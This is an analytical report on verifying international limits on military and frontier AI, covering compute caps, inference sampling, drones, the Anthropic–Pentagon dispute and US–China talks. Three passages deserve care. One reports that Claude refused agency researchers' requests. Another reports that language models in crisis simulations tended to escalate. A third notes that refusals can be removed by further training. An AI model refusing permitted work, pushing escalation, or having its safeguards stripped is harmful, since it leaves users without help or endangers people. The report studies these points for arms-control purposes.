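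## Verifying how AI is built and verifying how it is used

Even an almost complete register of data-center chips could reveal nothing about the small chips in a country's drones. All eight cases have similar gaps, though in different places. The table gives rough judgments on the same four questions for each case.

| Case | What an outsider must observe | Who can observe it | What the check would expose | Would cheating be found in time? |
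|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Secret software and procedures | Only the state itself | Ways to disable or trigger the arsenal | Perhaps not before a launch |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | The software in every drone | Mostly the state itself | Targeting code and its weaknesses | Not before a surprise attack |
| Sealed combat records | Orders and launch times | An international body, if the state cooperates | Tactics, crews and sensors | Months after the attack |
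| Drone wreckage | Receivers, logs and software | Whoever holds the wreck | What the defender knows about the drone | Months after first use |
| Bans without inspectors | The purpose of germ research, or the cause of eye injuries | Defectors and spies, or doctors | Biodefense and trade secrets, or very little | After 14 years for germs, sooner for lasers |
| Training-compute thresholds | Training logs and chip use | The developer and its regulator | Model size, data and methods | Yes, if the developer declares the run honestly |
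| Data-center inspections | What the chips compute, and any hidden sites | Inspectors with devices, and spies | Models and military computing capacity | Possibly during the run, once the technology exists |
| Chip tracking | Where each chip is and who uses it | Chipmakers and exporting governments | Rough locations and customers | Within days, if someone investigates |

The last three cases concern chips and computing. Cheating in these cases usually requires thousands of chips and takes weeks or months, so monitors have hardware to look for and time to find it. In most of the other cases, the decisive evidence is a piece of software or someone's intention.

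### The Oxford ratings

The most direct published comparison is a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. They rated several kinds of agreement twice, once assuming that governments implement the agreement today and once assuming five years of serious effort on verification.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
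| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data-center computing | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons rank slightly above data centers today, probably because some weapons checks, such as inspecting a drone's wiring or sealing records of its attacks, need no speculative technology, while nobody has built the equipment for checking data centers. After five years of work the order reverses, because data centers mostly need engineering work on the network devices and the joint facility. The main obstacle with weapons is that an adversary can use nearly any detail of the design to devise countermeasures, and better engineering removes only part of that danger.

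The ratings rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. The second is that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. The third is that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to regulate that work in detail. If these assumptions prove too pessimistic, the "Yes" for data centers should still hold, but the "Limited" for weapons may be too low.

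The "Yes" is nevertheless a forecast by experts, and it depends on governments doing the work and making the joint facility secure. The weapons rating covers only rules about the AI inside a weapon, not general features of the hardware. A cap on a drone's size or endurance could therefore be much easier to verify than "Limited" suggests.

### Why use is harder to check than training

Frontier training runs are rare, large and slow. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take 10,000 H100s about 84 days. Writing a 500-token answer with the trained model takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, so training it takes as much computing as writing 90 billion such answers.

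If an army gave this model to 1,000 staff officers who each asked it 100 questions a day, generating the answers would take about 4 × 10^19 operations a day, not counting the computation needed to read long documents. A single server with eight H100s could hold a compressed copy of the model and do this work at about 6% of its peak speed. The server would fit in an ordinary office, where a satellite could not photograph it as it could the training cluster.

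Training also draws power in a distinctive pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among declared inference, as long as the chips worked in step. Over a long run, the test caught most of the hidden training within a day. But a power meter cannot show whether an officer is asking for a list of targets or a list of spare parts.

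Harack and colleagues give several reasons why rules on use are harder to verify. People use models in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and checking use requires more private or secret information than checking training. A small amount of use can do serious harm, so monitors may have to examine a large share of all use. Context matters too, because someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a computer network may be defending the network or attacking it, and the model's answer could be identical in both cases.

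Checks on training cannot show how a model is used, because anyone with the weights can copy it. Inspectors could verify every step of a training run and correctly report that it stayed within the agreed limit, and the developer could then give a copy of the model to the army. The report would still be true, but a rival could not learn from it whether the army uses the model to schedule trucks or to choose bombing targets.

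A limit on training works best when the danger comes from the model existing at all. If no state trains a model above a certain size, no army can use one. The limit helps much less when the danger comes from how people use a model that the agreement allows.

Monitors could narrow the gap between verifying how a model is built and verifying how it is used by controlling copies of the model. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping a model in a small number of secured places, and Baker and colleagues describe weights that only monitored chips could decrypt. Monitors might then be able to verify even small-scale use of a frontier model through two of the six layers Baker and colleagues describe, the chips' own security features and the network taps. Neither way of controlling copies would help with a model whose weights were already public.

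### Military secrecy and mobile hardware

The category that receives a "Yes" is data-center computing, which includes both training and use, at military as well as commercial sites. The ratings therefore don't show that civilian AI is verifiable and military AI is not. Harack and colleagues single out weapons because weapons are both mobile and secret.

Four examples show how secrecy and mobility each make verification difficult. A company's chatbot and a military model that summarizes intelligence both run in data centers, while a delivery drone and an attack drone carry their software with them. The delivery drone is mobile but not very secret, so its maker could probably let a regulator read the code and install a tracker. The intelligence model is secret but stays in one building, where monitors could seal the equipment and record its traffic. The attack drone is the hardest of the four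 to verify because its secrecy rules out the checks that would work on the delivery drone, and its mobility rules out those that would work on the intelligence model.

A host might be able to keep a military data center's location secret by building it into a shipping container, an option that Harack and colleagues want studied. After a first inspection, the host would move the container to a secret site, where it would stay in digital contact with the monitors through the host's network. If it lost contact for too long, the host would have to bring it back for another inspection.

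The idea is speculative and has some strange weaknesses. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and find the container by noting when its sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. The host also could not replace broken chips without another inspection, so it would need spare capacity.

Containers could also help separate training from use. Two states might agree to run only existing models in their hidden containers and to do all major training at known sites. If one state began to leave the agreement, its training sites would be exposed to attack, but much of the computing that its armed forces relied on would survive. Harack and colleagues think this would give both sides less reason to strike first. This depends on both states believing that training is what shifts power between them, which would be less plausible if longer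 reasoning by existing models brought large military gains.

The technical scope for verification therefore depends largely on whether hardware is fixed in place or can be inspected, but secrecy limits how much verification a state will tolerate. The distinction between data centers and devices fits the evidence better than the one between civilian and military AI, though neither is enough by itself to explain what can be verified.

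### Checking what an army asks its models

Suppose two governments agree that their armed forces will not use large models in data centers to select individual people for attack. The host would first file what Harack and colleagues call an inference plan, which would identify the permitted model and the chips it may run on, list forbidden topics, and set limits for different kinds of users.

During operation, recording devices would hash every exchange, covering the question, the answer and the model's fingerprint. The host would keep the text and send its rival only the hashes. The rival would then choose exchanges at random, and the host would encrypt them and send them to the joint facility. Computers there would confirm that the text matched the hashes, run the model again, and search the text for forbidden uses. The rival would learn only whether the sample complied.

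As with sealed combat records, the host would have to hand over every hash before its rival drew the sample. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same order to check computing that customers rent from strangers, who might secretly run a cheaper model. Under its design, the strangers also cannot tell a customer's request from a test.

Rerunning a language model may not reproduce its original answer, even when both runs are honest, because these models usually choose each token partly at random. *DiFR* (2025) has both sides use the same source of randomness, and reports that this method detects even subtle changes to how a model runs. The paper does not include tests on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models in which a draft of several tokens is checked at once. Mathematical proofs that a model ran correctly would avoid the rerun, but they are slow. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that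 earlier approaches can take minutes per query for large models.

These tests concern companies with a motive to save money. A state that owned the data center would have more ways to cheat, most simply by leaving the worst exchanges out of the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, so that the host could not choose what to record. The design is still an outline, and it deliberately leaves open how to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

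As with audits of drone attacks, random sampling would be more likely to catch repeated violations than a single one. Suppose the army's data center handles a million exchanges a day, and 100 of them break the rule. If the joint facility checks 1,000 exchanges a day, it has about a 10% chance of finding a violation on any given day and about a 95% chance over 30 days. But if the army breaks the rule in only one exchange, while planning a decisive strike, the chance is 0.1%. A secret training run would have to use far more computing power than a single exchange.

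The facility also has to recognize violations. A computer can check fairly reliably which model ran, how long it ran and whose account was used, but it can determine the purpose of a question much less reliably. For example, an officer might ask which of six buildings has the most cars outside at night, and the answer could guide either a relief convoy or a missile. Harack and colleagues add that the scheme cannot by itself verify work in which the model uses outside tools such as the internet, because information could enter or leave through them. Military planning software would probably need many such connections.

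Scher notes that many AI companies already run programs called classifiers over their customers' exchanges to detect prohibited uses. He expects it would be easy to add another prohibited subject but very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything.

### Where the chain breaks

When an army installs a model in a drone, monitors lose most of the conditions that made these checks possible. They can no longer seal the hardware in a known building or container and watch it continuously. The drone may be out of contact for its whole mission, and a gap in the record could result from cheating, jamming or a crash.

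Harack and colleagues divide the life of such a weapon into three stages: developing the model, installing it in the device, and using it. The methods for data centers could verify development. Verifying installation would require the speculative pairing hardware described earlier, and verifying use would require something like sealed records. If verification failed at installation, inspectors could not be sure that the weapon was running the model they had tested.

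Another possibility is to build the rule into the drone's chip. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already stop working above certain speeds and altitudes, to prevent their use in guiding ballistic missiles. A drone's chip could in theory do the same if its software broke an agreed rule. But while a receiver can calculate its speed, enforcing a rule about targets would require a second program to check what the first was doing. That program would use scarce computing power, and the drone's owner could study it to learn how to evade it. Armed forces would also be reluctant to carry a weapon that might switch itself off in combat.

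Autonomous weapons are most useful when an enemy jams communications, which is also when their use is hardest to check. If a drone depends on a model in a data center, monitors could in principle record the commands the model sends. But jamming that link gives the army a strong reason to move the model onto the drone, where nobody can monitor it.

### A compute limit for armed forces alone

Limits on computing power are the most measurable kind, and military users are the most worrying, so one response is to limit computing power only for military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, June 2026) proposes this. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but write in their own names.

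Their argument is partly political. General limits on compute are contentious because they could slow innovation, invade privacy and shift economic power. A limit that covered only armed forces might avoid those objections. States would monitor military computing with tamper-resistant equipment, much as they have monitored nuclear activities.

The proposal depends on the hypothesis that compute is more closely related to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally, which Fujimoto and Benz have not tested. They call for experiments on how computing power affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, and they would make a treaty depend on the results.

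The hypothesis is most plausible for strategic planning, which may need large models and long reasoning. It is weak for drones, since training the recognition software in Russia's V2U takes about a millionth of the compute in the European Union's threshold. Baker and colleagues similarly note, in discussing limits on military models, that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow tasks.

Some of the evidence that Fujimoto and Benz cite for the dangers of military AI also raises doubts about a compute limit. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all tended to escalate. They included Llama-2-Chat, whose largest version took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the European threshold. A later study of 12 models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. These were simulations, and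 an army might trust a larger model with more important decisions, but the results give little reason to expect less escalatory advice from a smaller model.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the proposal gives up the main advantage of a compute limit, which is that inspectors who count all computing above a threshold do not need to know what it is for. Under the proposal, they would have to separate military computing from civilian work, a difficulty that Fujimoto and Benz list among the reasons why military AI may be harder to verify than biological weapons. A government could also have a civilian company train a model above the military limit, then give the weights to its army. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit the models that armed forces may use as well as those they train, and inspectors would again have to check use at the most secret sites.

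A narrower version might work as a first step. States could declare their large military data centers and accept a cap on the number of chips in them. This would limit how much planning and analysis they could do there, whichever models they used, and inspectors could count the chips without reading any of the data on them. The cap would not cover rented civilian computing or drones, and states would have to reveal how much military computing they had.

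### Limits written by developers

AI companies have also tried to limit military use of their models. The clearest test of such limits is the dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses," according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, while Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop these limits from its terms of use. In March, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and excluded its products from defense contracts.

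Courts have split over the government's response. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and the department has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses the company's products.

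The appeals court's reasoning gives a rare view of how such limits work in practice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government pointed to two incidents. At one agency, Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and Anthropic had objected that an operation the military might carry out would break the company's terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that concern reasonable even without hostile intent by the company.

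A model can refuse a request at the moment of use, when no inspector could intervene. But it can respond only to what the user tells it, and an officer who asks it to count vehicles in a photograph need not mention that the count is for a missile strike. If the army holds the weights, it may also be able to remove the refusals with further training, which takes relatively little computing. Anthropic could object to the operation only because it knew about it beforehand. Neither the model's refusals nor the company's objections reliably show what the department did with Claude.

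A developer can best check compliance when it runs the model on its own servers, where it can keep logs, screen exchanges and cut off accounts. For classified work, its reviewers would need security clearances and the government's permission to read the exchanges, and they might still not learn what happened after an officer copied an answer into another system. If the government runs the model on its own isolated network, the developer has to rely largely on what the government reports.

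Inside the government, military lawyers, inspectors general and members of Congress with clearances could also compare the contract with the records, and an employee could report a violation. As in national legal reviews of new weapons, the state under suspicion would control most of the evidence. A contract could strengthen these checks by giving independent auditors with clearances the right to examine a random sample of exchanges, using the kind of sealed record that two rival governments might use.

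Foreign governments have no such access, and a contract between a company and its own government gives them no rights. They learn about military use mainly from leaks and lawsuits. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, says that Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but this report does not establish what the model did. The department's demand for "all lawful uses" also does not show that it was using Claude in autonomous weapons or planned to.

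A developer's limits also apply only to its own models. An army that dislikes the limits can choose another supplier, train its own model or download one whose weights are public. China could not treat Anthropic's terms as an American commitment even while the Pentagon was using Claude, and it has less reason to now that the Pentagon has stopped.

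## How much verifiability decides which limits are achievable

Some of the eight cases are much easier to check than others, but verifiability alone does not show where diplomats, researchers and funders should put their effort. The argument for putting it into compute limits is that states will not accept restraint that could put them at a disadvantage unless they can check that their rivals are restrained too. Because they can check limits on computing power better than limits on the software in weapons, work on compute limits would be more likely to produce a limit that states adopt and obey. Each step of this argument is partly right.

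### Whether states need to check

A state that secretly kept a banned weapon could defeat an honest rival. Altmann points out that fear of this would tempt even honest states to keep some weapons of their own.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave verification similar weight in 2021. Its final report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* opposed a global ban on these weapons for three reasons. States had not agreed on a definition. They also could not verify compliance, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the weapons' code, and states were unlikely to accept that risk. Finally, the Commission expected Russia and China to make empty promises, so a ban would mainly restrict countries that obey international law. It considered such arms control technically unverifiable at the time, but wanted the Defense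 and Energy Departments to develop ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details.

The Commission might have opposed a ban even if states could verify it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that the Commission also objected because the United States and its allies would lose the benefit of these weapons in future wars. But the Commission left room for rules on specific technologies if states could verify them, so its concern about verification seems to have been genuine.

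In the same chapter, the Commission recommended a pledge that only humans would authorize nuclear use, while conceding that nobody could verify it. It thought the pledge could still be stabilizing, because a country would have less incentive to automate if it were confident that others had not. The Commission called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but that seems wrong, since in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does.

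Suppose a state values the outcome at 3 if neither side automates its nuclear launch decisions, 2 if it alone does, 1 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. If the state thinks its rival will refrain with probability p, refraining is worth 3p and automating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. It should refrain if p is at least 50%. Public doctrine and some knowledge of the rival's interests might provide that much confidence.

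If automating alone were worth 2.8, the state would need to be about 83% confident. If it were worth 4, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. The state would refrain only if it expected its rival to catch it and respond in time to take away the gain. Verification therefore matters much more when states are tempted to cheat.

The historical record supports this narrower claim. The ban on blinding lasers seems to have held without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth add that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. They also cite the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, a US-Russian nuclear agreement that had no verification system of its own, although inspections under START I continued until 2009.

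States have also broken rules when everyone could see the violations. Between the world wars, they agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships before getting the people aboard to safety. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning exposed itself to attack, and the rule collapsed in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure to how hard the rule was to obey in war.

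Governments can also use doubts about verification as a pretext. Altmann says this happened in past internal debates over arms control, when officials did not want to oppose an agreement openly. Verifiability was a major issue in dispute when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The National Academies reported on the technical issues in 2002 and again in 2012, when they found that monitoring had improved considerably, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. This suggests that better monitoring will not persuade a government that objects to the limit itself, although it does not prove that the original doubts were insincere, since senators also worried about maintaining the arsenal without tests.

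### What states could check now

The advantage of compute limits is largely a forecast. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues expect that governments could verify rules on data-center computing only after five years of serious effort.

Until then, inspectors could count chips but could not reliably tell what the chips were computing without seeing secrets. A treaty could compensate by giving inspectors more access or by using a blunter rule, such as a ban on all large clusters. The compute limits that states could check soonest are among the hardest to accept, because more access would expose more secrets and a blunter rule would stop harmless work along with frontier training.

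Some military limits can be verified without new technology. As Lamberth and Scharre note, states can regulate features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size, weight or payload. In 2027, a cap on the size of armed drones would probably be easier to verify than a cap on training compute. So the second step of the argument holds for weapon software but not for every limit on military AI.

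Some research on verifying frontier AI now involves both the US and China. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who are Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Daley cites work that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but he does not think this shows that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

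Governments would also have to build institutions at home. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The US government could hardly vouch to China for information it does not collect. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more authority over its companies but divides oversight among several bodies.

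### What else makes a limit achievable

Even if states can check a limit, they must also find it worth accepting and negotiate it while it is still useful. The table gives rough judgments for three possible limits.

| Input | Human control of nuclear launch | Ban on autonomous weapons | Cap on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals check it? | Hardly at all | Poorly in advance, partly afterward | Fairly well, after investment |
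| Shared interest | Strong | Divided | Uncertain |
| Cost of restraint | Low for most states | High where jamming is heavy | Possibly very high for the leader |
| Parties needed | Nine | Dozens | Two at first, then other countries with chips |
| Time available | Probably years | Short, since such weapons may already be in use | Short, as algorithms improve |
| Existing forum | UN and NPT meetings, US-China talks | Geneva talks | None that is negotiating a cap |

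A cap on frontier training might fail even with excellent monitoring, mainly because of what countries would give up by accepting it. Daley notes that a large enough lead in frontier AI might give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. The country that was behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no incentive to take part. In his view, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

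Suppose two governments are racing for a prize worth 100. One thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the other thinks its own chance is 50%. The first wants at least 70 to stop racing and the second wants at least 50, so no division of the prize satisfies both, even with better monitoring.

Now suppose both believe there is a 30% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 100, or 49, to the first government and 0.7 × 0.5 × 100, or 35, to the second. If a cap removed the danger, they could agree to split the 100 into 55 and 45, and each would get more than it expects from racing. This example overstates the cap's value, because a real one would also delay the benefits of better AI. But it shows why evidence that both governments are in danger could help them reach an agreement more than a better sensor would.

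Under Daley's proposal to declare and monitor large training runs, both governments would give up less than under a cap, because they could keep training. A government in the lead that rejected a cap might accept this in return for warning of what the other was doing, if it thought its lead was temporary. The agreement could therefore be easier to reach than a cap, but it would also reduce the danger less, which could disappoint people who want a cap.

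A compute limit has advantages besides verifiability. Scharre and Lamberth observe that complicated arms agreements have tended to succeed when few parties had to agree and when the rules applied to building or deploying weapons in peacetime. An American-Chinese compute agreement would fit that pattern. Many proposed rules on autonomous weapons would have to work during a war and among many countries, as the submarine rules did.

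Time is short for both kinds of limit. The Center for American Progress argues that controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or capital. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades, developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley says that work on AI cannot take that long, and wants short rounds of joint testing before governments fix their negotiating positions.

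Each government also needs an office responsible for negotiating. The Straits Times reports that China's Foreign Ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. An American negotiator might therefore have to settle a disagreement among these agencies before offering access to data centers.

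### The record in late 2026

The weapons talks have made more diplomatic progress than we would expect if verifiability decided which limits are achievable. They have a mandate to develop an instrument and the support of most states, but no agreed plan for verification. In 2024, Altmann found it striking that verifiability was not yet prominent in the debate about banning autonomous weapons. Governments may be able to agree on a text partly because they have put off this problem, but it is much less clear whether they would obey that text.

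Compute limits have the opposite problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) designed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the design because the parties would not trust one another. But no governments are negotiating such a treaty.

The American-Chinese dialogue has a much more modest purpose. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented AI talks as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides would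 share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

None of this requires either government to limit its computing. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* says that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and do not amount to arms control. It compares them to confidence-building measures, such as the Cold War hotline, which help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them, the Vienna Document. The American-Chinese incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi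 meeting* (2026).

The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen on 19 November concerned military decisions, which are among the hardest things to verify. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes Bessent's account of it, in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The first phrase is broader, because a drone attack on a single truck is a military decision but probably not a major action. China's Xinhua news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

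VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. This suggests that leaders find some unverifiable promises easier to make than verifiable ones, perhaps because the unverifiable ones are vague and easy to keep. The understanding is only weak evidence of how states will act.

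AI companies have shown more interest in verification. On 28 July 2026, leading figures at all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools that would help humanity deliberately pace automated AI development. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, tools that let countries coordinate in this way, often called verification technologies, would allow Washington and Beijing to slow down without naively trusting each other.

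This request, "Pacing the Frontier," makes a serious research program more likely, since the companies have the chips and engineers needed for realistic tests. But companies can endorse research without accepting a limit on their own training, and they cannot open a military data center to Chinese inspectors. Their government has not committed to a limit either. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, though he also said it needed careful watching.

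On this record, a pledge about nuclear launch is the easiest of the three limits to adopt, and most states have their own reasons to keep it. A cap on frontier training is more likely to be strongly verifiable than a ban on autonomous weapons, but it is not clearly more achievable, because the leading states may want it even less. An agreement to declare and monitor large training runs looks like the most promising way to use this advantage in verification.

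### What would change the ranking

A successful joint test would do the most to strengthen the case for compute limits. American and Chinese engineers could monitor a real training run while independent teams tried to hide a second run and steal secrets from the monitors. Daley recommends agreeing beforehand on which attacks to test and publishing confidence intervals where possible. If the monitors found the hidden run within days and leaked very little, the test would provide evidence for the Oxford forecast. The gap in verifiability between weapons and data centers would narrow if sealed combat records survived jamming and forgery attempts in a similar trial.

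The effect of a proven violation would depend on how it came to light. If monitors exposed a secret training run before it finished, governments would have more reason to trust compute verification, but if a defector revealed it two years later, opponents could fairly say the monitors had failed. Proof that an autonomous weapon had killed many civilians might increase support for a ban even without inspectors, as horror at particular injuries helped earlier bans, but it might also persuade other armies that they needed the same weapon.

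Better algorithms could remove the advantage of compute limits. At Epoch's central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 180 in the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for developing verification. About 180 H100s, drawing roughly 250 kilowatts, could then produce a capability that now takes 32,000. At the slow end of Epoch's range, it would take about 1,600 H100s.

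These figures may overstate the danger from small clusters, since many algorithmic improvements seem to help mostly at large scale. The most capable new models may also still need huge data centers, in which case a compute limit would restrain them. But if a few hundred chips, or long reasoning by an existing model, became enough for a decisive military advantage, inspectors would have very little hardware to look for, and limits on frontier AI could become almost as hard to verify as limits on the software in a drone.
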